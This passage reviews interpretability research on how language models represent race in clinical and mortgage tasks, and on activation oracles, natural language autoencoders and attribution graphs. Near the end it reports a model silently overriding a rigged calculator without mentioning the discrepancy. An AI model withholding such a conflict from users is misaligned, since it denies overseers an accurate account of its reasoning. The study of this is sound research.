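*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examined how two small Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, represent hospital notes. It used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features but don't trace the links between them. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black was active on the words "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

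They then asked the models whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning this feature up increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt made the models state the patient's race first, but none of the reasons they gave mentioned race.

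Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race. That seems too strong, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police. Turning the feature up may have added violence to the model's representation of the patient directly, rather than through an inference from race.

When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88 percent were Black, and removing the feature lowered this to 46 percent. But in more realistic tasks, such as looking for signs of a disease in a patient's notes, removing all the race features the researchers had identified changed the models' leaning toward "yes" or "no" by 2.9 percent at most. The models treated Black and white patients differently in those tasks too, so the cause was probably elsewhere. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with medical concepts in realistic cases. The feature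 fails the test for a generalization because altering it shifts some judgments but leaves related ones almost unchanged.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England report the opposite situation, an association inside a model with no visible effect on its decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate, but the difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end. The researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions by adding a multiple of the average difference to the activations in the middle layers. This worked much better in one direction than the other, and in Qwen2.5 the more effective direction was the opposite one.

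They tried multiples from 5 to 40, so these reversals don't show that race affects ordinary applications. Gemma's judgments of the unaltered applications had no racial pattern, so the association wasn't affecting them, but different instructions could change that. Another language model reworded the instructions so that Gemma disfavored applicants with Black-associated names, without openly asking it to. If a counterfactual test finds no bias, that result therefore applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor tested. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the difference to particular features and couldn't.

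### Putting internal states into words

Other methods produce sentences instead of graphs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on about a million examples, which took only 10 hours of processor time for an 8-billion-parameter model. An auditor could give an oracle the activations produced when a model processed Dan's file and ask whether the model represented him as fleeing.

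The question can influence an oracle's answer, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that simple rewording of the question moved its oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction, and that the oracles confidently gave made-up answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

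A natural language autoencoder needs no question. One model describes an activation in a few sentences, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, which researchers measure like this:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average)

For three Claude models, the share of the variation in one layer's activations reached 0.6 to 0.8. This does not measure a share of the model's behavior.

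The method has exposed at least one bad inference. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the message contained any plausible cue. The model seemed to have inferred from very little evidence that the user was really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. A model trained on these examples would learn that people who write certain kinds of English want an answer in another language.

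The descriptions are unreliable in their details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were true more often than those that didn't. On a classification test, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 led to the right answer 86 percent of the time, up from 83 percent before the main training. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during that training. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as they trained other models by the standard method.

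Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more basic objection. Suppose a description of Dan's file reads, "A young man is running from a theft, and the model is inferring that he is guilty." The first half might be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second half, which is the part an auditor wants, could be false without lowering the score much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions by editing them and feeding the edits back into the model. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the output matched the edit about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show that an activation affects the output, but not that they show it plays the role described.

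*Would this change your answer?* tested whether these methods help to predict a model's behavior. One case involved a background generalization about computer code. The researchers asked Gemma 3 to explain a function with inputs named "max" and "min". The function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 answers Gemma said 2 to 9, as if any function with inputs of those names must return numbers between them. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

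The researchers collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Opus did no better with activation oracles, autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behavior it produced. But for the edits that did change the behavior, the autoencoders' descriptions included the causal link between the feature and the behavior in only 0.6 percent of cases.

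*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found a similar split. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an essay's writer from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so the descriptions can bring out a conclusion the model has reached but doesn't report. The descriptions were less useful for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on that test stopped improving early in training, and a better design didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. A generalization largely consists of what the model would do in other cases, so an auditor may be unable to read one from a single activation, however good the description.

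### Whether anyone has traced the weighing of evidence

No published study seems to trace how a model internally weighs conflicting evidence about a disputed event. The nearest work on courts is about law. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) kept the facts of each case fixed, replaced the statute or precedent with an unrelated one, and read the developing verdict from the model's internal states. Models named the correct authority in at least two-thirds of their answers, but on one set of American cases, replacing it changed the verdict at most 21.7 percent of the time.

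Medical diagnosis is closer to Dan's case, because a doctor also reasons from signs to a hidden fact. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain on the upper right side of her abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its answer was disturbed vision. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features for it were active. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder or bile duct disease.

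This graph contains an interim probandum, the evidence for it and a competing explanation, so it is the best published match for part of a Wigmore chart. But it came from a textbook case, and the researchers had less success with a harder one, a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath. Haiku asked about chest pain, a good question for distinguishing heart failure from a blocked artery. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph of this second case whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. That comparison is the likelihood ratio, which an auditor would most want to find in Dan's case.

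Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a conflict between two sources by giving Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An attribution graph showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and that this answer influenced its report more than the tool's result did. The graph doesn't show whether the model follows a general belief that tools are less reliable than its own arithmetic. To find out, researchers would have to vary the tool's record of accuracy and the difficulty of the sum, then see whether the same link inside the model decided the answer each time.
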